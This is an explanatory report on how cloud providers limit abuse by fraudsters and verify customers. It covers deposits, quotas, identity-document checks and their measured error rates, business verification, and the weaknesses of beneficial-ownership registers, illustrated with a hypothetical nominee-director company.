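These figures are rough because mining income changes with the coin's price and the hardware. If Google catches a miner within three days, eight cores will have earned less than 50 cents, which might not cover the cost of a phone number, an email address and a card. Allowing GPUs would multiply the income by six and could make the same account profitable.

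### Deposits and earlier bills

leaf.cloud's answer was to ask new users for a refundable deposit larger than a miner could earn in a month. If the user doesn't pay the next bill, the company takes the money from the deposit. It chose this over stricter checks for repeat signups because virtual cards and temporary phone numbers had made those checks less reliable, and because checking more traits would block more honest people.

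Based on the table's figures, a $5 deposit would cancel out the earnings from a month of mining on eight cores. If the account could also use GPUs, the deposit would have to be about $28. Banning GPUs therefore lets a provider ask honest new users for a much smaller deposit, which matters most to students and people in poorer countries.

A deposit has two weaknesses. A thief can pay it with a stolen card, and the provider may then have to refund the cardholder. The deposit also has to be large enough to offset what the abuser gains. Mining is one of the least profitable uses of a server, and someone who sends spam or resells access to AI models could earn enough that a $5 deposit wouldn't deter them.

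Providers can also collect money earlier. If an account uses $10 of computing a day, a customer who disappears just before being billed leaves about $300 unpaid under monthly billing, but $70 under weekly billing. Taking full prepayment, as Google does for some payment methods, leaves nothing unpaid unless the payment itself was fraudulent. As a milder measure, Microsoft may place a temporary hold on a pay-as-you-go customer's card before the billing date to secure a later charge. If the hold failed, Microsoft could act before the bill grew.

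### Reclaiming and withdrawing free resources

Several providers take back free resources that nobody seems to be using. AWS may do so after three months without use, with 30 days' notice. Microsoft may remove computing resources from a free account after more than 30 days of inactivity. The discussion page *Oracle Cloud halving always free resources on the 15th June* reproduces Oracle's rule, which says Oracle may reclaim a free server if its processor, network and, on some models, memory use all stay below 20% over seven days. Brief peaks in processor use don't count.

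Idle rules free up capacity from forgotten or hoarded accounts, but they are nearly useless against miners, who run the processor as hard as they can. They are more likely to affect someone like Joanne, whose website of photographs might get ten visitors a day. They can also stop active servers by mistake. In *OCI has reclaimed idle (NOT!) Always Free compute resources*, a customer complains that Oracle stopped servers the customer was working on, even though the servers' measured use was above the threshold.

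A provider can also shrink its free offer or end it, as Heroku did. On 15 June 2026, Oracle halved its free allowance of Arm-based servers from four cores and 24 GB of memory to two cores and 12 GB. InfoQ's *Oracle Quietly Halves Free Tier Ampere A1 Compute Limits* (2026) reports that Oracle did not announce the change and that some users found out when their servers shut down. Oracle's support staff reportedly told paying customers that they could keep the old allowance, but Oracle's documentation still applied the new limits to "all tenancies".

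Oracle didn't give a reason for the cut, so it isn't evidence that abuse had risen. The cut roughly halves what an abuser can get from each fake account, but it reduces every honest user's allowance by the same amount. Ending a free tier is the surest way to stop freejacking of that tier, but it also loses the most goodwill and future customers.

### Honest learners and paying abusers

The main advantage of limits is that they work even when the provider doesn't know who the customer is. A provider can cap its losses from an account whose owner has lied about everything, without collecting passports or waiting three days for someone to review them. Limits are also less harsh than refusal for honest customers, who can start small and ask for more.

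But some honest customers need what the provider withholds. In *$300 Free Trial is useless without GPU Quota*, a Google Cloud user wants to test one AI model on one GPU before deciding whether to pay, but has a GPU quota of zero despite the credit. Paying doesn't always help. The customer in *Cloud Run GPU Quota Not Activated After 50+ Hours on Paid Account* (2026) had upgraded more than two days earlier and still had no GPU quota. In *Unable to increase GPU quota*, someone training a Korean speech model reports that a request for a single GPU, estimated to cost $35 to $140 a month, was automatically refused even though billing is active.

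These are only forum complaints, and people who got their GPU have no reason to post there. They do show a harm that wouldn't appear in the provider's fraud figures, because a learner who gives up looks like any other trial customer who didn't upgrade. Providers could reduce this harm by offering newcomers one GPU for a few hours against a deposit. At the mining rates above, even a $10 deposit would exceed what a miner could earn in that time.

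Limits do much less against someone willing to pay. The front company that employs Joanne can leave a deposit, pay small bills on time and wait for its quotas to rise. Limits on size also don't stop harm that needs very little computing. A single small server can host a fake login page, and it would fit within the free allowance of any of these four providers.

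## Asking for identity documents

Most customers are never asked for identity documents. A provider has to ask for them when a reviewer suspects something is wrong with a particular account, or when the law in a customer's country requires providers to know their customers and collect documents from everyone. In either case, limiting the account isn't enough.

### What reviewers ask for

AWS sends its requests by email. In *this account is currently blocked and not recognized as a valid account* (2024), a customer pasted one into AWS's support forum. AWS wrote that it couldn't validate important details and had put the account on hold. It asked for a current utility or phone bill showing the customer's name and address. If the cardholder was somebody else, it asked for documents for both people, preferably with a bank statement for the card. It also invited the customer to send a business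 name, a website and an explanation of how they expected to use AWS. The customer posted on 1 January, had until 3 January to reply, and had no bill in their own name.

AWS sometimes asks for photo ID. In *Suspended AWS Account*, Subair (2026) describes sending a government identity document and proof of the payment method.

Google Cloud's *Verify Your Payment Information* says that Google may respond to suspicious activity by asking for the account owner's photo ID and an image of the card or a bank statement. Customers submit these through a form linked in an email. Their projects keep running while Google reviews the documents, but Google may suspend customers who miss the submission deadline. A reply in *Billing account verification not working*, a Google forum thread, tells customers to show only the last four digits of the card and says that reviews generally take less than four hours.

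Google says it asks for identity documents to confirm that the customer is the authorized owner of the payment method, so the document check extends the card check. It would probably stop the thief who has Joanne Pike's card details, unless he also had a convincing copy of her ID.

A utility bill is weaker evidence than a passport because it has no photograph and few security features, and a reviewer usually can't check with the company that issued it whether it is genuine. Its main use is to show that the address on the account is real.

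### Genuine requests that look like phishing

An unexpected email that threatens to close an account within days unless the recipient uploads personal documents looks like phishing. Darren, a new AWS customer, received such a request after entering a valid card, address, email and phone number. He took it for a "high level phishing scam", reported it, and planned to mail a printed copy to friends in the federal government. Although his caution was sensible, his account stayed blocked.

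Spam filters can make the same mistake. Subair found AWS's request in a spam folder after AWS had suspended the account. About three days later, Subair was still waiting, with client projects offline. *AWS Account Suspended Despite Completing Verification Before Suspension* describes another customer who sent the documents in time but still lost access for six days. AWS then wrote that it no longer needed the documents, but didn't explain the suspension.

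Relying on email can also leave a customer with no way to submit documents. In *Suspended AWS account, root email broken because Route 53 domain stopped resolving*, the customer's main email address used a domain registered through AWS. The domain stopped working after AWS suspended the account, so the email containing AWS's secure upload link bounced. AWS would not send the link elsewhere or change the address during the suspension. One support agent said the customer could attach the documents to the support case, but another deleted them.

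That customer could still sign in to AWS's support centre, which suggests that providers could show every document request inside the account, where a phisher can't put one, and use email only to tell customers to sign in and look. AWS already does something similar in India, where customers can see their status and submit documents on a page in their account settings. A customer who receives a suspicious request can protect herself by typing the provider's address into her browser instead of following the link.

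### AWS India and the rule behind its check

India's cyber incident agency, CERT-In, requires cloud providers, data centres and sellers of virtual servers and VPNs to keep certain facts about every customer, not just those a reviewer finds suspicious. Under its *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022), these include the customer's validated name, address and contact number, purpose in hiring the service, and "ownership pattern". Providers must keep the information for at least five years after the customer leaves. The Ministry of Electronics & IT's *CERT-In extends timelines for enforcement of Cyber Security Directions* (2022) extended the deadline for setting up the validation to 25 September 2022.

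At signup, AWS asks customers with Indian addresses for their main purpose in opening the account and their type of ownership. A company must also name a "key managerial person", such as a director. An individual can then use a PAN card (India's tax card), a voter ID card or a driving licence. A business can use a PAN card or its certificate of incorporation.

AWS checks whether the document number is valid and whether the name associated with it matches the customer's contact or billing name. The match must be exact, so a shortened middle name could fail. A customer who fails can correct the details and resubmit, but can't use any AWS services before passing. Existing customers must also pass to keep their access, and anyone who later changes the name or document may have to repeat the check.

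This is much better evidence of legal identity than a phone code, because it shows that a person or company with that name and number exists. But AWS's published steps don't include a selfie, so they don't show that the person signing up is the person on the card. The lookup should catch an invented number, but not a copy of someone else's genuine document.

The check also establishes less about ownership than CERT-In's wording suggests. The directions don't define "ownership pattern", and AWS seems to meet the requirement by recording the customer's legal form, such as a company or partnership. AWS doesn't ask who the shareholders are, and a certificate of incorporation wouldn't prove who ultimately owns the business.

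### Real-name registration at Alibaba Cloud

On Alibaba Cloud's Chinese site, an individual verifies her identity through Alipay, a payment app that has already verified her. Alibaba Cloud's *Individual identity verification* lets her either scan a code with Alipay and agree to share her details, or type her name and ID number and, if they pass, scan her face. The guide doesn't name the records used for this second check, but the government issues the ID numbers, so Alibaba or Alipay probably consults a state database.

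The first method does let a cloud provider reuse another company's KYC, because Alipay shares the customer's identity once she agrees. The face scan gives better evidence of who is present, since anyone holding her unlocked phone might be able to press "agree".

Alibaba Cloud keeps identity separate from payment. A customer can verify her identity with her own Alipay account and then pay from a relative's or a company's. The cloud account legally belongs to the person who passed the check, and she can't transfer the verification. Alibaba Cloud therefore warns businesses not to use an employee's personal verification, because doing so could cause a dispute when the employee leaves.

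Companies have four routes, according to Alibaba Cloud:

- The company's legal representative, the person registered to act for it, scans their face in Alipay. The company supplies its name or its registration code, and the check usually takes a few minutes.
- An employee provides the company's bank details and a photo of its business licence, and confirms their own identity through Alipay. Alibaba sends a small deposit to the company's account. This takes one to seven business days.
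- The legal representative authorizes the check through a personal Alipay account, and the company uploads its licence. A reviewer takes one to three business days.
- The company authorizes the check through its own Alipay account and uploads its licence, with the same wait.

The face scan is the fastest option and probably the strongest, because it links a living person to a particular company. The deposit shows that the employee can see the company's bank account, which is decent evidence of a connection, but they might only work in its accounts department.

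Foreign providers also follow real-name rules in China. When customers sign up for its China regions, AWS requires the contact's name to match their ID card and asks for a business licence.

| Check | Who faces it | What the provider compares | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS review | Customers AWS flags | Bills, card statements and sometimes photo ID with the account details | The customer has papers that fit the account |
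| Google Cloud review | Customers with suspicious activity | Photo ID with a card or bank statement | The customer probably owns the payment method |
| AWS India | Customers with an Indian address | Name and document number | The named person or company exists |
| Alibaba Cloud, individual | Every individual buyer on the Chinese site | An Alipay identity, or a name, ID number and face | The named person probably took part |
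| Alibaba Cloud, enterprise | Every company buying on the Chinese site | Company details with a face, bank account or Alipay account | Somebody connected to the company took part |

None of these checks would expose the front company that employs Joanne, because she could pass any of them that accepted British documents.

### How a remote document check works

A fuller check asks the customer to photograph her document and her face. The US standard for such checks, NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, isn't written for cloud signup, but it sets useful limits on errors. A typical check has five steps:

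1. **Image capture.** The customer photographs the document during the session instead of uploading an old file. The software looks for signs that the image came from a real camera.
2. **Authenticity tests.** Software examines the layout, fonts and printing, and looks for traces of a screen or a photocopy. If the document has a barcode or a machine-readable strip, the software compares it with the printed text. NIST allows systems to accept up to 10% of fake documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones.
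3. **Data lookup.** The service compares the name, number and date of birth with the issuer's records or another reliable source. NIST also requires a check that the person isn't dead.
4. **Selfie match.** Software compares the customer's face with the photograph on the document. NIST allows one false match in 10,000 comparisons with the wrong person, and one false rejection in 100 comparisons with the right one.
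5. **Liveness test.** Software looks for a printed photo, a mask or a screen in front of the camera. An active test asks the customer to do something, such as turn her head, while a passive test only analyses the image. NIST's limit is that fewer than 7% of impostor attempts may succeed.

The selfie match stops someone from using another person's genuine passport. It doesn't stop a forger whose fake passport carries their own photograph, because the faces match and the forger is live on camera. The authenticity tests and the data lookup have to catch that forgery. The lookup may be unavailable for a foreign document, which matters a lot to a cloud company with customers in most countries.

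AI companies now use such checks too, sometimes because of risk rather than payment. Anthropic could ask a user with a valid credit card for ID because it is worried about what the user might do with the model. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says users may have to verify themselves when they try to use certain capabilities, or during integrity and safety checks. They need a physical government ID and may need to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept scans, screenshots or digital IDs. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that a spokesperson said in June 2026 that a policy change taking effect in July would apply to a small group of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and would give them a way to appeal.

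### Error rates in government tests

The best public measurements come from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which tested commercial systems in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, the department tested seven systems on ID documents from Maryland and California and on fakes supplied with the help of its own investigators. Five accepted too many fakes to meet the test's minimum standard, and four rejected too many genuine documents. One rejected over 97% of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of the fakes.

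Microblink, the vendor with the best result, reports accepting 0.88% of fakes and rejecting 3.15% of genuine documents. Another system accepted 13.8% of fakes but rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents. The table applies these rates to 10,000 hypothetical applicants, of whom 100 have forged documents.

| System | Forgeries accepted, out of 100 | Genuine documents rejected, out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
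| One that just meets NIST's limits | 10 | 990 |
| Microblink | About 1 | 312 |
| The system with the fewest false rejections | About 14 | 59 |

Even the best system would reject about three honest people for every forger it caught. A provider that automatically closed accounts after a failed document check would mostly close the accounts of honest people. It should let people retake a blurry photo or see a human reviewer, but it must also limit retries. If each attempt with a forgery had an independent 10% chance of success, a forger would have a 41% chance of passing within five attempts.

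NIST's 10% limits come from an earlier round of DHS tests, as Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* explains. DHS didn't publish the detailed document results from that round. Arun Vemury, who works on the DHS tests, said only that the error rates "were quite large", according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*. The limits probably reflect what vendors could achieve as much as what is safe.

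Selfie matching did better. The department tested 16 systems with 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten met all the minimum standards and five met the stricter goals, but three of the 16 rejected more than half of genuine matches (Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*). The median system made 11 times as many false matches when the impostor was demographically similar to the person on the document. One of the five best, made by Shufti, made 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons (1 in 5,000). Providers should plan around this harder test, since people who borrow an ID are likely to choose one from somebody of the same sex and a similar age.

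Liveness results fell in between, with only one of 12 passive systems meeting the minimum standard for stopping fakes, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. That system, made by Paravision, let through 1.7% of attacks and took 2.3 seconds. An active system from Idemia let through 3.3%, rejected 4.8% of genuine users and took 23 seconds. Active tests take more effort from customers but aren't necessarily more secure.

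A customer's lighting and phone also affect how often liveness checks reject genuine people. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial liveness systems on pictures of 634 volunteers, taken on three kinds of phone. The vendors had set their systems to reject about 1% of genuine people. In office light, seven of the nine systems kept rejections below 3% on every phone. Four did when volunteers took their own selfies with an automatic app, and only one did in low light. One system rejected 66% of genuine users on an iPhone in low light but only 4% on a Samsung phone.

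These errors add up over a whole check. If the document test rejects 3.15% of honest customers, the selfie match 1% and the liveness test 2.8%, about 7% will fail at least one of them, assuming the failures are independent. Howard and colleagues' model predicts the 2.8% rate for a typical system when customers take their own selfies.

### Forged documents and generated faces

*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026) describes how cheap convincing fake documents have become. An underground site called OnlyFake sold pictures of fake passports and driving licences for about $15 each, and its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000. Das and colleagues also tested publicly available detection models on synthetic ID cards that were not in the models' training data. Even the strongest model accepted more than a quarter of the fakes.

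Vinogradov (2026) thinks the danger from image generators may be overstated. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, he found that they could copy a document's general appearance but not the textures produced by its materials and printing methods. He also suspects that OnlyFake relied mainly on templates and ordinary image editing, perhaps using AI for portraits and signatures.

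The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Vinogradov judged images as a forensic expert would, while a cloud provider's software may get only one compressed phone photo, so a forgery that wouldn't fool an expert could still pass. It also makes little difference to the provider whether a $15 fake came from an image generator or a template. Vinogradov's study was qualitative and used simple generation attempts, so it doesn't show the limit of what a determined forger could do, especially with newer models.

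The DHS results don't settle the question either. They cover documents from only two American states, a small sample of what a global provider receives, so Microblink's 0.88% might not hold for AI-made fakes or foreign passports.

The liveness figures above cover only presentation attacks, in which someone holds a fake up to the camera. They don't show whether a vendor can detect an injection attack, in which a fake image or video, such as an AI-generated face, enters the system digitally without passing through a real camera. NIST warns that liveness tests make injection attacks harder but don't cover every case, so it requires services to look for virtual cameras and tampered devices, and to analyse the images for signs of forgery.

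Document checks can still deter bulk abuse. A $15 fake costs nearly 60 times as much as a phone verification with a US number, and far more than the $1 earned per account in the earlier example. As with phone numbers, the price won't deter someone who needs only one account.

### What document checks cost customers and providers

Delay is the most visible drawback. Anthropic says its check typically takes under five minutes, while the AWS customers above waited days. The delay does the most harm when the provider has already switched off servers that a business depends on. Google's practice of leaving projects running during a review is much easier on honest customers, though it also gives a thief a few more hours to use them.

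Asking for documents at signup will also make some people give up, though the large providers don't publish how many. Suppose one in ten honest applicants would abandon signup if asked for ID. A provider with 100,000 honest applicants a month would lose 10,000 of them by asking everyone, but only 200 by asking the riskiest-looking 2%. This is probably why providers ask only flagged accounts for documents unless a law requires more.

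Other customers are willing to comply but don't have an accepted document. In *Unable to complete AWS customer verification*, an applicant in India had only an Aadhaar card, the national identity card, and AWS doesn't list it as acceptable. CERT-In's directions don't tell cloud providers which documents to use, so AWS seems to have chosen to exclude it. By contrast, E2E Networks' *Customer validation* shows an Indian cloud company using Aadhaar to check customers against government-authorized databases.

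People with ties to more than one country can also have trouble. The customer in *AWS account verification keeps getting rejected* lived outside the US and owned a US company. AWS repeatedly rejected the company's registration papers, tax letter and bank statement without saying what was wrong.

To reduce exclusion, NIST provides for "trusted referees", who are trained to help applicants who can't pass the normal check, such as homeless people, disabled people, older people and people without a bank account. NIST also says that face-matching systems must not perform more than 25% worse for any demographic group than for the population overall. A cloud provider could offer a referee by video call, which would be expensive for a free trial but reasonable for a customer whose business is offline.

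The last drawback is that stored documents may leak, and people can't change their face or date of birth as they can a password. Anthropic leaves ID images and selfies with its supplier, Persona, instead of copying them to its own systems. This reduces the number of copies, but a supplier that serves many companies is also a more attractive target, and SC Media notes that users have criticised Persona's retention policies. E2E Networks says it keeps only enough to prove that the check took place, and not the full Aadhaar number.

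Other providers could copy that approach and delete the images once a review ends, where the law allows. CERT-In's five-year rule requires Indian providers to keep validated names and addresses but doesn't mention pictures of the documents. Leaked pictures would also weaken checks elsewhere, particularly those that accept a document without a selfie.

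## Checking a business and who owns it

To verify a business customer, a provider has to find out whether the company exists, whether the applicant is authorized to act for it, and who controls it. Confirming that a company exists is much easier than finding out who controls it, but most signup forms check neither.

### What choosing "business" changes

When Ravi chooses a business account on the older AWS route and enters "Kestrel Analytics", he gets the same features as with a personal account. AWS's general signup steps don't include checking the company name, so AWS would probably accept a misspelled or invented one.

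India is an exception, because AWS checks companies' documents there. A company that uses its tax number must also supply its date of incorporation and upload a picture of the tax card. A certificate of incorporation carries a 21-character company number that anyone can look up on a government website.

The "key managerial person" whom the company must name can be someone in charge of operations rather than a director. AWS's published steps don't include verifying that person's identity or asking whether they approve of the account. So the Indian check shows that the company exists, but not that the applicant is authorized to act for it.

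### Stronger checks on a company

Providers often have a financial reason to check a business's tax number. In the EU, a business customer with a valid VAT number usually accounts for the tax itself, so a provider that accepts a false number may owe the tax. The European Commission runs a free lookup called VIES, which shows whether a number is valid and, for some countries, the company's name and address. If the lookup returns no name, anyone who has copied another company's number from an invoice will pass. A missing number isn't suspicious in itself, since small businesses may not need to register for VAT.

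A company register usually lists a company's legal name, status, address, date of incorporation and directors. Looking a company up is probably the most useful of all the checks for the effort it takes, because a program can do it in seconds. It can also help show whether the person signing up has authority to act for the company, since a director usually does. But the engineer who opens a cloud account is rarely a director, so the provider would need a director to confirm that the engineer has permission.

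Dun & Bradstreet, a business data company, issues nine-digit business identifiers called **D-U-N-S numbers**. Its records can include a company's phone number, which a provider can call to ask whether Ravi works there. The records also link subsidiaries to parent companies, so the provider may be able to trace Kestrel Analytics to Kestrel Holdings. It won't necessarily be able to trace either company to Mei Tan, because the links are between companies.

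**Domain control.** The provider gives the applicant a code to publish in the settings of the company's internet domain. This is better evidence than a company email address, because every employee might have a mailbox but few can change those settings. It doesn't show that the person who published the code is authorized to sign contracts for the company.

**Credit checks.** A provider that bills by invoice can buy a report on a business customer's filed accounts, payment record and court judgments. The report is useful for an established business, but a new company has no record, so the provider will probably ask it to pay by card or in advance.

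| Check | Does the company exist? | May the applicant act for it? | Who controls it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name typed into a form | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Tax number | Yes, if the name matches | Not shown | Not shown |
| Registry lookup | Yes | Only if the applicant proves to be a listed director | Sometimes names shareholders or declared owners |
| D-U-N-S number | Usually | Only if the provider calls the company | May name parent companies |
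| Domain control | Only that somebody runs the domain | Suggests a connection | Not shown |
| Credit check | Yes, with a trading history | Not shown | May name parent companies |

Only the registry lookup has much chance of naming a person who owns the company, and that depends heavily on the country.

### The 49,000 rejected partners

Microsoft has more reason to vet the companies that resell its cloud services than to vet individual customers, because a fraudulent reseller could do far more damage. Resellers set up and bill their customers' accounts and often have privileged access to them.

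Between April 2024 and April 2025, Microsoft rejected 49,000 fraudulent partnership enrolments, or about 134 a day. It doesn't say how many companies applied, which checks caught the fraudulent enrolments, or how many honest applicants it turned away. One group might also have applied many times. The count is evidence that people try hard to become fake partners, but it doesn't measure how many succeed.

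Microsoft describes its vetting only in general terms, but it says that partners are financially responsible for their customers' fraudulent purchases and unpaid bills. It advises partners to validate customers before providing services. If Kestrel buys Azure through a reseller, the quality of the check on Kestrel may therefore depend on a small firm that is also mainly concerned with getting paid.

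### Why a company record seldom names the owner

According to *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022), company registers traditionally recorded, at best, the legal owner of the shares. That owner may be another company, or a nominee who holds the shares for somebody else.

Nominees can also serve as directors. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021) describes professional stand-ins who may serve hundreds of companies without knowing what the companies do or who owns them. A nominee can pass the most thorough identity check because the passport and the face are real, but the check doesn't reveal who owns the company.

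One person directing hundreds of unrelated companies is a warning sign, but it can have an innocent explanation. Singapore, for example, requires every company to have a director who lives there, so foreign founders commonly hire a local resident for the role.

Layers of holding companies also make owners harder to identify. At each layer, the provider may need a record from another country, which may charge a fee, publish in another language or keep its shareholder data closed. Multiplying ownership percentages across layers can also miss people who have control. If a woman owns 60% of a holding company that owns 40% of a business, she controls the holding company and can vote its whole 40% stake. A provider that only multiplies the percentages would put her stake at 24% and miss her, because the usual threshold is 25%.

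Small differences in wording can also change who counts as an owner. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) describes a beneficial owner as someone with at least 25%. The UK company registrar's guide, Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026), sets its share test at more than 25%. If four founders own a quarter each, all four meet the first test and none meets the second, although the UK also counts people who have control in other ways.

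Some countries created registers in which companies must declare their beneficial owners, but the reliability of these declarations depends on how well they are checked. Findley and colleagues found that the UK register had accepted a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and a Mr XXXXXX. False entries under ordinary names are harder to spot than jokes like these.

### How readily firms sold untraceable companies

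The best evidence on how ownership checks work in practice comes from the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman. In 2010–11, they and their assistants emailed almost 3,800 firms that set up companies for clients, in more than 170 countries. They posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company to limit their liability, reduce their taxes and keep their affairs confidential. In each email they asked what the company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed.

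The researchers counted a reply as fully compliant if the firm required an authenticated copy of photo ID, such as a passport, partly compliant if it accepted an ordinary copy, and non-compliant if it offered a company without requiring any ID. They made 7,146 approaches in the first round and about 5,400 when they repeated the experiment in 2020–21.

| Outcome, as a share of approaches | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
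|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Fully compliant | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Partly compliant | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Non-compliant | 8.7% | 10.0% |

Among firms that replied, 22% asked for no ID in the first round and about a quarter in the second. In the second round, a customer would have needed ten approaches on average to get an offer of an untraceable company, compared with 11 a decade earlier. The researchers give that difference little importance, because the second pool of firms was larger and the industry had changed. But they didn't find the clear improvement they would have expected after ten years of new rules on ownership.

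Untraceable companies were easier to get in rich countries than in tax havens. In the first round, a customer would have had to approach more than 25 firms in offshore centres to get one, but only about ten in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues) also found significantly lower compliance in OECD countries. In the US, 78% of approaches got no answer, but 274 of the 660 replies (42%) offered a company without asking for ID. On this evidence, a provider may have less reason to trust a company from Delaware than one from the Cayman Islands.

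*Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) found that offering to pay a premium reduced compliance, while mentioning international law had no significant effect.

These experiments measured offers made by email, not completed sales, so some firms might have asked for a passport later. Still, the researchers had asked which documents were necessary, and they followed up when a firm didn't answer that question.

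### What the banks did

A cloud provider might hope that a company's bank has already identified its owner. Findley and colleagues also tested whether banks do this. They legally incorporated a dozen companies, including some in places that banks should treat as risky, such as Pakistan, Papua New Guinea and the British Virgin Islands. They then emailed about 5,000 banks up to three times each to ask for a corporate account.

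Banks answered 3,532 of 15,563 emails, or 22.7%. The researchers phoned a sample of banks that had ignored an earlier test email, and more than three-quarters were unreachable. Most of the unanswered emails therefore probably didn't reflect a judgement about risk.

Findley and colleagues combine the bank results with those from the second round of company-formation firms. They put non-compliant replies at 4% of approaches in the text but 7.3% in the table. With either figure, more replies were at least partly compliant than non-compliant.

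A more worrying result for cloud providers is that about a third of the banks' replies asking for identity documents didn't specify that the documents had to belong to the owner, according to Findley and colleagues. The assistant who wrote the email could apparently have sent their own passport instead. A cloud provider would make the equivalent mistake if it checked Ravi's passport and recorded Kestrel as verified.

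Banks also barely distinguished between high-risk and low-risk companies, if at all, according to *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024). The abstract released with the data (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, *Replication Data for Banking Bad?*) instead describes banks as "moderately responsive to risk", with small effects. Stating a turnover of $30 million instead of $500,000 made no significant difference either. The researchers suspect that staff followed a standard procedure regardless of who was asking.

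An email enquiry isn't a full application, and many banks would have learned more before opening an account. Even so, a company's bank card is weak evidence that anybody has traced its owner. The law has required banks to trace owners for years, and supervisors can fine them. A cloud provider that used the same forms but had no supervisor would probably do worse at tracing owners.

### Ownership registers in late 2026

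The public record is getting worse in the US, better in the UK and harder to see in much of the EU.

The US Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in 2021, required tens of millions of companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the financial crime bureau of the US Treasury. Reporting began in January 2024. FinCEN exempted domestic companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026. It will delete the information that US companies and US persons have already filed.

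Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) explains that a foreign company must still report its non-US owners if it has registered to do business in a US state and no other exemption applies. Kestrel Analytics probably wouldn't have to register just to rent servers from an American provider, so it would probably report nothing.

The loss mainly affects investigators, since the database was never open to the public and cloud providers weren't using it. If a Delaware company rents servers and misuses them, there will often be no official record of who owns it, and investigators will have to start with its bank or the agent who formed it.

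Banks must still identify the owners of their company customers. Since February 2026, they have had to do this only when a company opens its first account, when they learn something that casts doubt on the information, or when their own risk procedures call for it. On 17 November, FinCEN proposed to make this change permanent. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), the proposal would also confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and work authorization when other risk factors justify it, and would stop them from accepting an individual taxpayer number in place of a Social Security number. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

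None of the three changes addresses the weakness that the bank experiment exposed. Under the existing rule, a bank verifies the identity of the people a company names as its owners, but it can generally take the company's word that they own it.

Since 18 November 2025, new directors in the UK have had to verify their identity before they can form a company. People with significant control, the UK's term for beneficial owners, must do so within 14 days of incorporation. By 11 November 2026, 88.1% of live companies had complied and another 11.4% were on a route to compliance or enforcement, according to Salvador's *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (2026). After a year, the registrar had verified more than 12 million appointments, and the checks had led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data, according to Companies House's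 *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026).

In September 2026, the Insolvency Service announced its first prosecutions over identity verification (*Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House*, 2026).

This should stop names like Mr XXXXXX and make it much harder to use a stolen identity. But verification shows only that the person named on the register is real, not that she is the true owner. A nominee could verify her own identity and then falsely declare that she is the owner. The record would look in order but be misleading, though investigators could at least find and question her.

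A 2015 directive required EU countries to create ownership registers, which they later had to open to the public. Campaigners used Slovakia's public register to find that the Czech prime minister was the sole beneficiary of a large agricultural company, according to Transparency International EU. But in November 2022, the EU's top court ruled against open public access. *The interplay between corporate transparency and personal data protection* (Allioui, 2026) calls that judgment a serious setback for the fight against money laundering.

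A new directive sets out who may see the registers, but many countries are late in applying it. On 25 September 2026, the European Commission sent formal notices to 18 of them, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, and gave them two months to respond. After that deadline, Abbott Pugh (2026) found in *Two months on* that some had passed a law but did not yet have a working way to request access, and found no sign of new steps by others.

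Some registers that are still open will close. Соколова and Николов (2026) report in *България затваря достъпа до действителните собственици на фирмите заради ЕС*, for the news site Mediapool, that Bulgaria will end free access to its register by 17 December 2027 and admit only certain categories of people.

Ordinary shareholder lists are becoming less open too. Seventeen minority shareholders challenged a Latvian law that let anyone download shareholders' names, addresses and identity numbers. In September, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026) held that EU law doesn't allow countries to put such data online without conditions on access, such as requiring people to show a legitimate interest.

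The shareholders' concern was reasonable, since a fraudster could use the same data to impersonate them. But a cloud provider may now have to request a European company's ownership data from a register, give reasons and wait, instead of looking it up automatically. The practical alternative is to ask the company for the documents.

### A two-week-old company

Suppose the man who hides behind Joanne Pike now wants a cloud account in a company's name. Harrow Lane Data Ltd, an invented company, was registered in England two weeks ago with Joanne as its only director. A foreign holding company owns all its shares, a second holding company owns the first, and the man owns the second. Harrow Lane has a genuine registration number, a tidy website and a business debit card.

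| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Email, phone and domain control | Pass. Joanne controls all three |
| Payment card | Pass. A name check may return "not supported" because it is a business card |
| Registry lookup | Pass. The company is active and the number is right |
| Director's passport and selfie | Pass. Joanne is who she says she is |
| Authority to act | Pass. She is the only director |
| Tax number | Possibly nothing to check, as the company may be too new to need VAT registration |
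| D-U-N-S number | Little or no record |
| Credit check | No history, so the provider asks for a card or prepayment |
| Verified owner on the UK register | May still be missing, because the 14-day limit has only just arrived |

The only real failure is the credit check. The provider can solve that by taking payment in advance, which protects it from unpaid bills but gives it no information about the man.

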